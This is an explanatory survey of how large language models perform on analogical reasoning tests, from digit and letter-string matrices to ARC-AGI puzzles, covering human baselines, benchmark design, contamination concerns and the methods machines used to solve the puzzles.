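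In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. On contamination, Webb and colleagues replied that they had invented the Digit Matrices for the study, so the problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. This rules out memorised answers, but it does not show how much GPT-3 had been trained on rows of digits that repeat, count up or change places, which are common in ordinary text. Hodel and West concede that this is hard to check, because many researchers have no access to the training data, and even with access it would be nearly impossible to confirm that the data contain no such problems or variants of them.

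Webb and colleagues attributed the errors on shuffled alphabets to poor counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new order, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, which it typically used to look up the positions. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

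But some of the improvement may have come from the chance to reason at length rather than from the code. Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code could write at length and usually reasoned step by step before answering. Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation for another reason. They argue that one only has to look at the next letter in the list to know what follows a letter in a shuffled alphabet.

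The exchange showed that GPT-4 could solve these problems under some conditions, so its earlier failures didn't prove that the relations were beyond it. It didn't explain why the plain version failed. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), which tests newer models on letter strings, still calls it an open question whether success reflects reasoning about relations or learned patterns.

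### Moving the gap

None of these altered problems was a matrix. Lewis and Mitchell filled this gap by changing the Digit Matrices in two ways. In one version, the missing cell could be anywhere in the grid, not only at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits, except in progressions, because the symbols have no order. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 300 people recruited online. Both the models and the people had to produce their own answers.

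| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models again beat people on the original problems, which confirms Webb and colleagues' main finding with newer models and a larger group of people. They also did about as well when symbols replaced the digits. If they had only been recalling number sequences from their training data, their scores should have dropped sharply.

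Both models scored about 33 points lower when the gap was moved, while people did slightly better. The rules were the same and the change required no extra counting, so Webb and colleagues' explanation for the letter strings doesn't apply here. GPT-4 also understood the format, since it correctly located the missing cell in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell asked, though GPT-3.5 did so in only six.

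One possible reason is that when the last cell is missing, the model only has to continue the text, which is what language models are trained to do. With the gap in the middle, it has to use cells on both sides. Lewis and Mitchell also told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, so the models could not write out any steps first. People might also do worse on an unusual layout if they had to answer at once, but those in the study could take their time.

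This is the most informative result in the exchange because it concerns matrices and compares the models with people on the same altered problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find and apply the rules, but how well they did so depended on a detail of presentation that barely affected people. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason before answering, so the result may not hold for them.

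### Text matrices in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not steadily improved on GPT-4's 81%, mainly because researchers changed the problems. Urgun and Arı gave 1,200 RAVEN-FAIR matrices to four fairly small or older models. None was a reasoning model, though Urgun and Arı asked them to explain each answer. The models read an exact description of each panel, with properties such as size and angle given as numbers. They had no answer options to choose from and had to specify the missing panel themselves. A program then drew that panel and compared it with the correct one.

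| Model | Correct in a single attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.8% |

These figures are the best of five runs, so a typical run would have scored lower. But the models saw no answer options, so a guess had almost no chance of success, and a small error in size or shade could make an answer wrong. The lack of options also means that the repair that distinguishes RAVEN-FAIR from RAVEN did not affect their scores. More than a quarter of GPT-4.1-Mini's wrong answers came with a coherent line of reasoning. Its score rose to 53.9% when Urgun and Arı had it answer each question twice and try again if the two answers disagreed too much.

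*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested reasoning models on 200 newly generated matrices, whose cells held strings of characters and followed rules about the characters and the strings. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 got 54.0% when choosing from eight options and 60.5% when producing the answer. Two groups of nine people averaged 43.0% and 44.4%.

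GPT-5's lead is uncertain because individual people's scores varied widely and each group had only nine people, so a group's average could easily be off by ten points. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that people find text harder than pictures, since an earlier study reported that people scored about 81% on RAVEN's images. But the strings and the pictures were different problems, and Webb and colleagues' students found digit matrices about as easy as Raven's own items, so the strings may just have been hard puzzles.

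Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Haznitrama and colleagues ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning switched off because both had reached their output limit before answering. Grok 4 Fast then scored 69.0% with answer options, 15 points above GPT-5, and 55.5% without them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and 38.5%. Across the four models that allowed the comparison, switching reasoning off raised accuracy on questions with options and had no consistent effect on questions without them. Haznitrama and colleagues think the wrong options misled the models when they reasoned at length. Some of the lower accuracy with reasoning on may also have come from answers cut off at the output limit, which would be weak evidence about how well the models reason.

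They also gave ten models hints about which patterns to look for, but the hints made no reliable difference. If the models had mainly lacked knowledge of the kinds of rule, the hints should have helped, much as the fifth rule helped BETTERAVEN. The models' written reasoning points to other problems. Some models chose a grand rule, such as a symmetry across the whole grid, over a simple local one, and some named the right rules but then wrote a string that broke them.

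GPT-5 is well behind the systems that reached the top of the ARC-AGI scales in 2026, so its 60.5% does not show how well the best models can now solve text matrices.

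## What does an ARC-AGI puzzle ask for, and what was it built to measure?

The network that scored 98.0% on generated matrices was trained on 1.2 million similar ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles, François Chollet had already argued that a system's skill at a task is a poor guide to its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill with more training data.

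One way to give a program skill at a task is to build the knowledge in. A programmer can store the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses, and the program will never lose, though it has learned nothing. The other way is to train the program on a large amount of data. A Go program may play millions of games against itself before it beats a champion, more than the champion could play in a lifetime.

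Chollet therefore proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system is:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

- The **scope** is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. If it contains only board games, the result is the system's intelligence at board games and nothing wider.
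- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and w is a weight for how much the task counts.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.
- GD is **generalisation difficulty**, the share of the solution that remains unexplained by the best solution to the training examples. It is 0 if whatever works in training also works in the test.
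- P stands for **priors**, the share of the solution that the system had before training.
- E is **experience**, the relevant new information that the system receives in training.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet, discusses how to measure generalisation. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He expresses generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

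Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and each starts with half of the solution (P = 0.5). The first learns the missing half the first time it sees it, so E = 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The second sees the missing half seven times, learning nothing from the first six and all of it from the seventh. Information counts as new until the system has learned it, so E = 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the ratio is 0.5 / (0.5 + 3.5) = 0.125. The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but by this formula the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

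An ARC-AGI score is the percentage of puzzles solved, not a value computed from this formula. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, and outsiders seldom know enough about a commercial model's training to measure its experience.

Chollet instead designed the puzzles to control the other terms. A few demonstrations give the solver little experience, and rules that need only core knowledge limit the priors that can help. Because each puzzle has its own rule, practice on one should help little with the next. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-1, applies the definition to the puzzles by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the rule the solver infers from them as the skill.

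The ARC-AGI score leaves out whatever the system did before it saw the puzzle. If a model has trained on a million similar puzzles, the formula treats what it learned from them as priors and marks it down for them, whereas the same training can only help its ARC-AGI score. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it began publishing the cost per puzzle next to each score, arguing that a search with unlimited time could eventually solve everything. But that cost covers only running the system, not training it, so a heavily trained model can still look efficient.

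### A worked example

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle typically has two to five demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid, followed by one or more test inputs. Grids can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The very easy puzzle below uses the same format, with dots for black cells and letters for red, blue, green and yellow.

```
Demonstration 1
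. . .         . . .
R . .    →    R R R
. . .         . . .

Demonstration 2
. . B .         B B B B
. . . .    →    . . . .
. . . .         . . . .

Demonstration 3
. . .         . . .
. . .         . . .
. . .    →    . . .
. G .         G G G

Test
. . . .
. . Y .
. . . .    →    ?
. . . .
. . . .
```

The first demonstration fits many rules. The middle row might always fill, or the coloured cell might extend rightward to the edge. The second demonstration excludes both, because its top row fills and the colour also spreads to the left. The line could still follow the longer side of the grid, but the third grid is taller than it is wide, and its line also runs across. The remaining rule is that the coloured cell fills its row with its colour, so the answer is a grid of five rows and four columns, all black except for four yellow cells in the second row.

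Other rules also fit the demonstrations, such as "fill the row unless the cell is yellow", which a solver rejects only because it is needlessly complicated. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of ARC-AGI as a test of general intelligence, argues that these puzzles are a very specific kind of problem. Each has a single correct answer, and solving it always means finding the simplest rule that core-knowledge operations can express. Many problems outside the benchmark aren't guaranteed to work this way.

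The solver has to draw the whole output and, in a real puzzle, also work out its size. An output with 19 of 20 cells correct scores zero. There are 10²⁰ ways to colour 20 cells, so a random guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Solvers get two attempts at each test input. According to ARC Prize, some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and may take two guesses, and the second attempt also allows for ambiguities and mistakes that the designers didn't notice.

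### What the solver has to know already

The row-filling puzzle requires only that the solver can tell a coloured cell from its background and knows what a straight line is. Other puzzles draw on more of the core knowledge priors. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, list them as follows:

- **Objects**: a group of cells can form one thing, which persists when it moves or when something covers it.
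- **Goals**: an object can behave as if it were trying to get somewhere, like a line that finds its way around obstacles.
- **Number**: the solver can count a few things and tell which group has more.
- **Geometry and topology**: the solver recognises symmetry, and knows whether shapes are connected.

No puzzle should need language or facts about the world. The ARC Prize Foundation revised the list for its interactive games. Its paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), makes intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing, a separate entry and drops the one for number. It also bans letters, digits, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

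People already have these notions but a machine may not, so ARC Prize provides a training set meant to teach them. It compares this to learning the symbols of school mathematics before solving equations. Training a system on these puzzles is therefore within the rules, but nobody can say exactly where learning the notions ends and drilling for the test begins, especially for systems trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles.

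### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Many of the original puzzles could be solved by brute-force search. A programmer writes a list of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or cropping the grid, and a computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces every demonstration. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry to the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries between them solved 49%, mostly in this way. They concluded that close to half of the puzzles could be solved with computing power instead of reasoning.

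Brute force works best when rules take few steps. With 100 operations, there are 100 possible one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs. Vahdati and colleagues say that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps and that the same kinds of transformation recur in them. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved, and wrote new puzzles with larger grids, more objects and more complicated rules.

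Some of the new puzzles have several rules that interact. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In others, a single rule applies many times, and each step depends on the one before. In one of these, the solver lays objects end to end, and the position and direction of each depend on where the previous one finished, so placing the tenth object is practically impossible without having placed the first nine.

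A rule can also depend on context. In the row-filling puzzle, the coloured cell might fill its row if the grid had a grey border and its column if it didn't. In one real puzzle, the solver must stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

The fourth kind uses symbols whose meaning the solver has to learn within the puzzle. One grid contains a key, a set of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes. Other shapes in the grid also have holes, and the solver has to give each one the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The key means nothing outside the puzzle, so no one can have learned it beforehand. ARC Prize found that the reasoning models of early 2025 tried symmetries and mirror images on such puzzles, but did not treat the symbols as having meaning.

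That finding was also part of the design process, in which the designers studied where reasoning models failed and wrote puzzles to exploit those weaknesses. This is a sensible way to find out what machines can't yet do, but it means we can't infer from the very low first scores on ARC-AGI-2 how models would have done on a fair sample of reasoning problems.

### Who can see the puzzles

Only some of the puzzles are public. ARC-AGI-2 has four sets:

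| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Teaching the format and the core knowledge priors |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Letting developers test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models; live competition rankings |
| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize only | Final competition results |

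The semi-private set exists because the best commercial models run on their developers' computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send it the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage. The benchmark's repository, *ARC AGI 2*, reserves the private set for self-contained systems. Competitors submit their programs, which have 12 hours to solve the semi-private and private puzzles on four graphics processors with no internet connection.

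Scores can reveal a little about even a hidden set of puzzles, because a competitor who changes a program and sees its score go up has learned something about them. The four competitions between 2020 and 2024 all used the same 100 private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on them. In the 2025 competition, the live rankings used the semi-private set, and scores on the private set were released only at the end.

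The designers also made the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets equally hard for people. They gave each candidate puzzle to several volunteers and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Reviewers rejected any puzzle that a program written for another puzzle would probably also solve. A system that does much better on the public set than on a hidden one has therefore probably trained on the public puzzles or very similar ones.

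But the foundation came to recognise a drawback in matching the sets. If hidden puzzles resemble public ones closely enough, a developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same kind, check its own solutions, and train on those that work. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles could cover the range of likely puzzles so densely that few hidden ones would require much adaptation. The foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

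*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as digits, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The test prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain this code, but the model's reasoning still referred to the digits by the correct colours. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much the material helped, since knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

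### How ARC-AGI differs from Raven's

Solvers can guess or eliminate answer options in Raven's, and the options in the generated RAVEN set revealed the answer. ARC-AGI avoids these problems by having no options, but this means it also tests execution. A solver who understands the rule but colours one cell wrongly on both attempts gets the same zero as a solver who understands nothing, whereas in Raven's the first solver would probably have recognised the right option.

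Raven's uses fewer kinds of rule, and five types cover almost the whole Advanced form. The solver also knows where to look, since the rules nearly always run along rows or columns. An ARC-AGI solver has no such list and doesn't know in advance whether the rule concerns shapes, colours, counts or positions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) makes a similar comparison and describes ARC as more open-ended and requiring more search.

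Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a new rule, but the rules in the original puzzles combined familiar operations, which is why brute-force programs could solve so many of them. This makes the contrast with Raven's matrices less sharp. Someone who has practised on ARC-AGI puzzles knows to look for symmetry, holes and enclosed areas, much as someone who has practised on matrices knows to look for progressions.

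The tests also serve different purposes. Raven's ranks people, so it needs norms and items that many of them get wrong. Chollet wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that highly able people could solve more than 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, which makes it nearly useless for telling such people apart. ARC-AGI has no norms, and a machine's score is a percentage that can be compared with results from human volunteers.

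Raven's publishers kept the same items for decades, which let psychologists see scores rise between generations. ARC Prize, by contrast, defines progress towards artificial general intelligence by the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, so when machines catch up, it looks for new tasks in that gap to replace the old ones. A 2020 score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore can't be compared directly with a 2025 score on ARC-AGI-2.

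### Do the puzzles reflect one designer's choices?

Chollet chose the priors, designed the original puzzles and helped found the organisation that now runs the benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines who controls the various definitions of artificial general intelligence and notes that ARC-AGI's creators keep substantial control over how the tasks are designed and revised. Arkoudas and Batzoglou remark that the grid world has its own idiosyncratic priors. For instance, the rule that a coloured cell shoots out a line until it meets the edge of the grid has no basis in infant psychology.

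The theory behind the priors is also still changing. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which describes a program for solving ARC puzzles, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed four main systems of core knowledge (objects, actions, numbers and space) and considered a fifth for social relations. Later work has expanded the list to six. Chollet drew his list from this research, so he had to decide which parts to include and how to turn them into coloured grids.

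The foundation answers in *ARC Prize 2025* that people typically acquire core knowledge before age four and that all humans share it. Aguilera Briones reports that the benchmark's defenders also argue that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for humans. If the puzzles depended on Chollet's personal habits of thought, other people should struggle with them. The foundation's staff and partners wrote the new puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, so the benchmark is also no longer one person's work.

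The reply is convincing about people, though the evidence comes from a narrower group than the claim covers. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers completed a tutorial on the software first, and most were tested in San Diego, so their success doesn't show that four-year-olds or people unused to screens would find the puzzles natural.

The reply is less convincing for machines. As with Raven's, a fair comparison requires similar preparation, which for Chollet includes similar priors. A model that has never learned to see a block of digits as an object may fail a puzzle for that reason, even if it could otherwise have found the rule. Training on many grids could supply this prior and raise the model's score without improving its ability to learn new things.

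## How well do people do on ARC-AGI?

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle or game solved it, not that any one person solved them all. Individuals average around 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and complete about 42% of the public ARC-AGI-3 games they try.

A small invented example shows how both kinds of figure can be true. Five people try the same five puzzles.

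| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| Ben | solved | – | – | solved | – | 40% |
| Cara | – | solved | – | – | solved | 40% |
| Dev | – | – | solved | solved | – | 40% |
| Eva | solved | – | – | – | solved | 40% |

Every puzzle has at least two solvers, so the five people score 100% as a panel. Their average individual score is 44%, and the highest, Ann's, is 60%.

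If there had also been a sixth puzzle that only Ann solved, the average would have been 40%, and one puzzle in six would have lacked a second solver. Designers who require two solvers would drop that puzzle, which would bring the average back to 44% and the panel's score back to 100%.

The gap is just as wide in real data. *ARCANA* (2026) is a benchmark of grid puzzles whose rules are analogies to real things, such as Kepler's second law of planetary motion. In its two sets of human results, the average person solved 69% and 58% of the puzzles at the first attempt, while 96% and 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people.

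### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 online workers

Chollet and colleagues report that two people attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. They solved all 100 puzzles between them, according to the foundation's report on its 2024 competition.

Online workers did much worse on the public puzzles. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Most of them got five puzzles, drawn at random from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 evaluation puzzles. They had three attempts at each puzzle and no time limit, and after each attempt they learned only whether the answer was right.

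| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average accuracy, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average accuracy, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| People who solved every puzzle they got | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| People who solved none | 8.6% | 16.7% |

People solved 60.2% of the evaluation puzzles within two attempts, the number machines are allowed. The better of the two AI systems that LeGris and colleagues looked at, a program built on GPT-4o, solved 42%.

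The two testers probably did so much better than the online workers because they were better at puzzles than the average worker, or tried harder. Easier puzzles don't explain the gap, since Chollet and colleagues say the private puzzles have generally proved harder than the public evaluation ones.

Around three in ten of the workers' wrong answers had the wrong height or width. Where the size was right, about a fifth of the cells were wrong on average, so some of these people may have understood much of the rule. About one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input, which suggests that the person had given up or misunderstood the task. A second attempt raised the workers' accuracy on the evaluation puzzles by about a quarter, compared with less than a tenth for the two AI systems.

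Of the 946 people who got evaluation puzzles, 242 left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated how much this could have affected the average score. It would have been 55.9% if everyone who left had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

### ARC-AGI-2: 407 people in a conference room

Chollet and colleagues wanted their own figures, collected under the same conditions for everyone. Between November 2024 and May 2025, they tested 407 people, who worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every puzzle solved.

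ARC Prize describes its standard for keeping a puzzle as "two people in two attempts or less", and nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. The standard was slightly less strict than it sounds, because about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test input, and such a puzzle could go forward if two people each solved at least one of them. Chollet and colleagues add that each puzzle in the evaluation sets was completed by two independent testers.

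People solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted across all the candidate puzzles, including those the designers later rejected. Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of attempts at test inputs in the finished benchmark succeeded, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The evaluation sets are probably harder than the last two figures suggest, because the designers moved puzzles that most people solved easily into the training set.

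The testers were members of the public, and the 100% score comes from pooling their separate results. The Decoder reported an average score of 60% and wrongly attributed the 100% to "a panel of 10 experts".

The testers' occupations, programming experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to how well they did. Chollet and colleagues infer that the puzzles call on general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. The finding also makes it unlikely that the average is low just because many testers lacked technical training.

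People's solving times are less certain. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. But Chollet and colleagues recorded an average of 2.7 minutes on ARC-AGI-2, and the online workers took over four minutes per attempt on even the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Differences in the people and the software may explain some of the disagreement, but the tenfold increase in solving time is doubtful.

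### ARC-AGI-3: first runs in San Francisco

Whether a player has seen the games before matters a great deal. During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize collected results from people playing online but couldn't be sure they were playing for the first time, so it ran a controlled study at a testing centre in San Francisco.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. The plan was for ten people to try each game. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They got no instructions and only one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes on a game, staff prompted them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people completed all its levels.

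ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) lists results for the 25 public games. Those results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. One game had 54 players, far more than the others, so it weighs heavily in that total. If every game counts equally, the average is 45%.

The games varied widely in difficulty. All ten people who played r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. The private games are harder for both people and machines, so people's average on those is probably lower.

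Players can complete many of a game's levels without finishing the game. In bp35, which has nine levels, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more.

Even people who complete a game make many mistakes on the way. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 144 completed games, the players made 1,002 failed attempts, about seven per game, and recovered from 916 of them. On average, they set off a mechanism about 91 actions before they showed they understood it. These results don't measure how many people succeed, because the researchers admitted only people who had beaten a practice game within ten minutes and analysed only completed games.

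### Selection and effort

The two-solver rule guarantees the 100% figure, whatever people's abilities, because it excludes any puzzle that fewer than two testers can solve. The rule is still useful because it removes puzzles that are broken or practically impossible.

Requiring at least two people to solve a game doesn't guarantee that it is easy for most people. Suppose only one person in five can solve a game. If ten people try it, there is a 62% chance that at least two will succeed and the game will pass. Even a game that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing.

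momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their method to get a striking result. This is a fair criticism of the 100%, which readers could easily take for an average. But the contrast would have been large without that figure. People completed 42% of the public games, while the best models in March 2026 scored at most 0.5% on the semi-private ones. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models' score also penalises wasted actions and the semi-private games were harder, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

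Effort affects the averages too. Half of the failed attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games ended within six minutes, so many people must have given up well before the time limit. Participants earned $5 for each completed game and faced no penalty for quitting, so someone who was stuck could expect to earn more by moving on. The averages therefore probably understate what people could do if they persisted.

Some participants took this further and skipped rapidly through the games, looking for easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions on the grounds that these participants seemed to have misunderstood the incentives, though they may have understood them. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure ability, but it probably raises the success rate.

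The two studies also defined an attempt differently. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, a try of 30 actions or fewer didn't count. Participants got through about nine games per session, yet the 2,893 attempts come to only about six per participant, so a fair number of early exits may be missing from the record. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Giving up early therefore lowered the average on ARC-AGI-2 but might not have done so on ARC-AGI-3. Because of this difference, and because a game has many levels to complete, the drop from about 60% to 42% doesn't show how much harder the games are.

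### Which people should a model have to match?

LeGris and colleagues distinguish between how people typically perform and what people are capable of. They write that their averages describe online workers paid at a given rate, and would change with the pay, the time pressure or the mix of people. They expect a measure of whether anyone can solve a puzzle to be more stable. They acknowledge that a puzzle is more likely to be solved when more people try it, so this measure also depends on the study's design.

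ARC Prize's preference for the panel fits its definition of artificial general intelligence, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If two ordinary people can work out a game without training, the skill is within human reach, and a system that can't acquire it doesn't meet the definition. The foundation also avoids experts. François Chollet wrote on the forum Hacker News that many other benchmarks use people with PhDs as their baseline, whereas a large share of the ARC-AGI-3 testers were unemployed or under-employed.

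The panel is a demanding standard, though, because it combines the successes of different people, while a model has to take the whole test alone. A person who scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2 also falls well short of the panel, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks fluid reasoning, and we shouldn't conclude it about a model with the same score. The average person is a better comparison, and the early models failed by that standard too. In May 2025 the best systems that Chollet and colleagues list scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. An openly available model reached 87% in 2026, which is above the human average and below the panel, so whether that counts as human-level depends on the comparison.

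Comparing an AI system with the best person would require someone to take a whole evaluation set. The two testers of ARC-AGI-1 did this, but most of the online workers saw only five puzzles each. At least a third of them solved every puzzle they were given, and it is unknown which of them would have solved all 400 in a full set.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compares a model's number of actions with that of the median person who completed the level. It originally used the second-best person, but found that luck affected this baseline. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess could rule out the shortest solution. The median is less sensitive to one lucky run, but it excludes everyone who never completed the level, so it represents typical successful players rather than typical people. In the game bp35, the median for the last level is based on two of the 14 people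 who tried the game.

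## How did machines come to solve the static ARC-AGI puzzles?

After a short introduction to the format, the average person solves about 60% of the puzzles in either the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set or ARC-AGI-2. The best program of 2020 solved 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and by February 2026 a commercial model had reached 84.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Every method has to work out an answer from a few demonstrations, and the methods differ mainly in where the candidate rules or answers come from.

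### Searching through hand-written operations

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of grid operations he had written by hand. The program contained no neural network.

A list of such operations might include "extend each coloured cell to the left edge" and "extend each coloured cell to the right edge". Neither operation alone solves the row-filling puzzle from earlier, but applying one after the other does, so a search would find the answer at two steps. If the list had no operations that could combine to fill a row, the program would fail however long it ran. The programmer supplies nearly all the knowledge, since the program only tries combinations of the operations it is given.

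### Language models, alone and in a search

Base language models did worse. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, both answering directly. These models write an answer one cell at a time and can't go back to correct a cell, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. They also have no separate step for testing their rule on the demonstrations.

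GPT-4o did much better as part of a search. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had it write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the demonstrations and kept those that reproduced every output. This system solved 42% of the public evaluation puzzles in LeGris and colleagues' comparison with people. The 5% comes from a different set of puzzles, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. GPT-4o could write operations that Wind would have had to devise in advance, and running the programs provided a check that a direct answer lacks.

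### Training on the puzzle itself

In 2024 a team called the ARChitects won the competition with 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They used test-time training, which means updating a model's weights on the examples of the very puzzle it is about to solve. A typical version works like this:

1. Hide the output of one demonstration and treat it as a practice question, with the other demonstrations as examples. The row-filling puzzle has three demonstrations, so it yields three practice questions.
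2. Rotate and reflect the whole puzzle. There are eight orientations, which makes 24 practice questions, and swapping the colours makes thousands more. After a quarter turn the rule becomes "fill the column", but the rotated demonstrations show this, so the question is still fair.
3. Adjust the model's weights until it answers the practice questions well.
4. Give the adjusted model the real test input, then restore the original weights before the next puzzle.

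The ARChitects also used the different orientations to choose between candidate answers, since a correct answer should look right in every orientation. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 in each of three orientations, and gives answer B 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. B looks better in the first orientation, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.125 for A and 0.048 for B, so A wins.

In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT found that test-time training made models up to six times as accurate as models that had only been fine-tuned on such puzzles. This comparison measures how much a model gains by adapting to each puzzle as it solves it. The models still needed earlier training on other puzzles of the same kind.

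### o3 and the price of a correct answer

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 arrived in December 2024. It wrote long chains of reasoning, without having its weights retrained on each puzzle, and OpenAI sampled many chains per puzzle. ARC Prize tested a preview version at two settings.

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Semi-private ARC-AGI-1 | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
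| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The higher setting used 172 times as much computation and scored about 12 points more on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower setting cost about $20 a puzzle, then raised the estimate to about $200 based on OpenAI's prices for a similar model. At 172 times those amounts, the higher setting would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle by the first estimate or $34,000 by the second.

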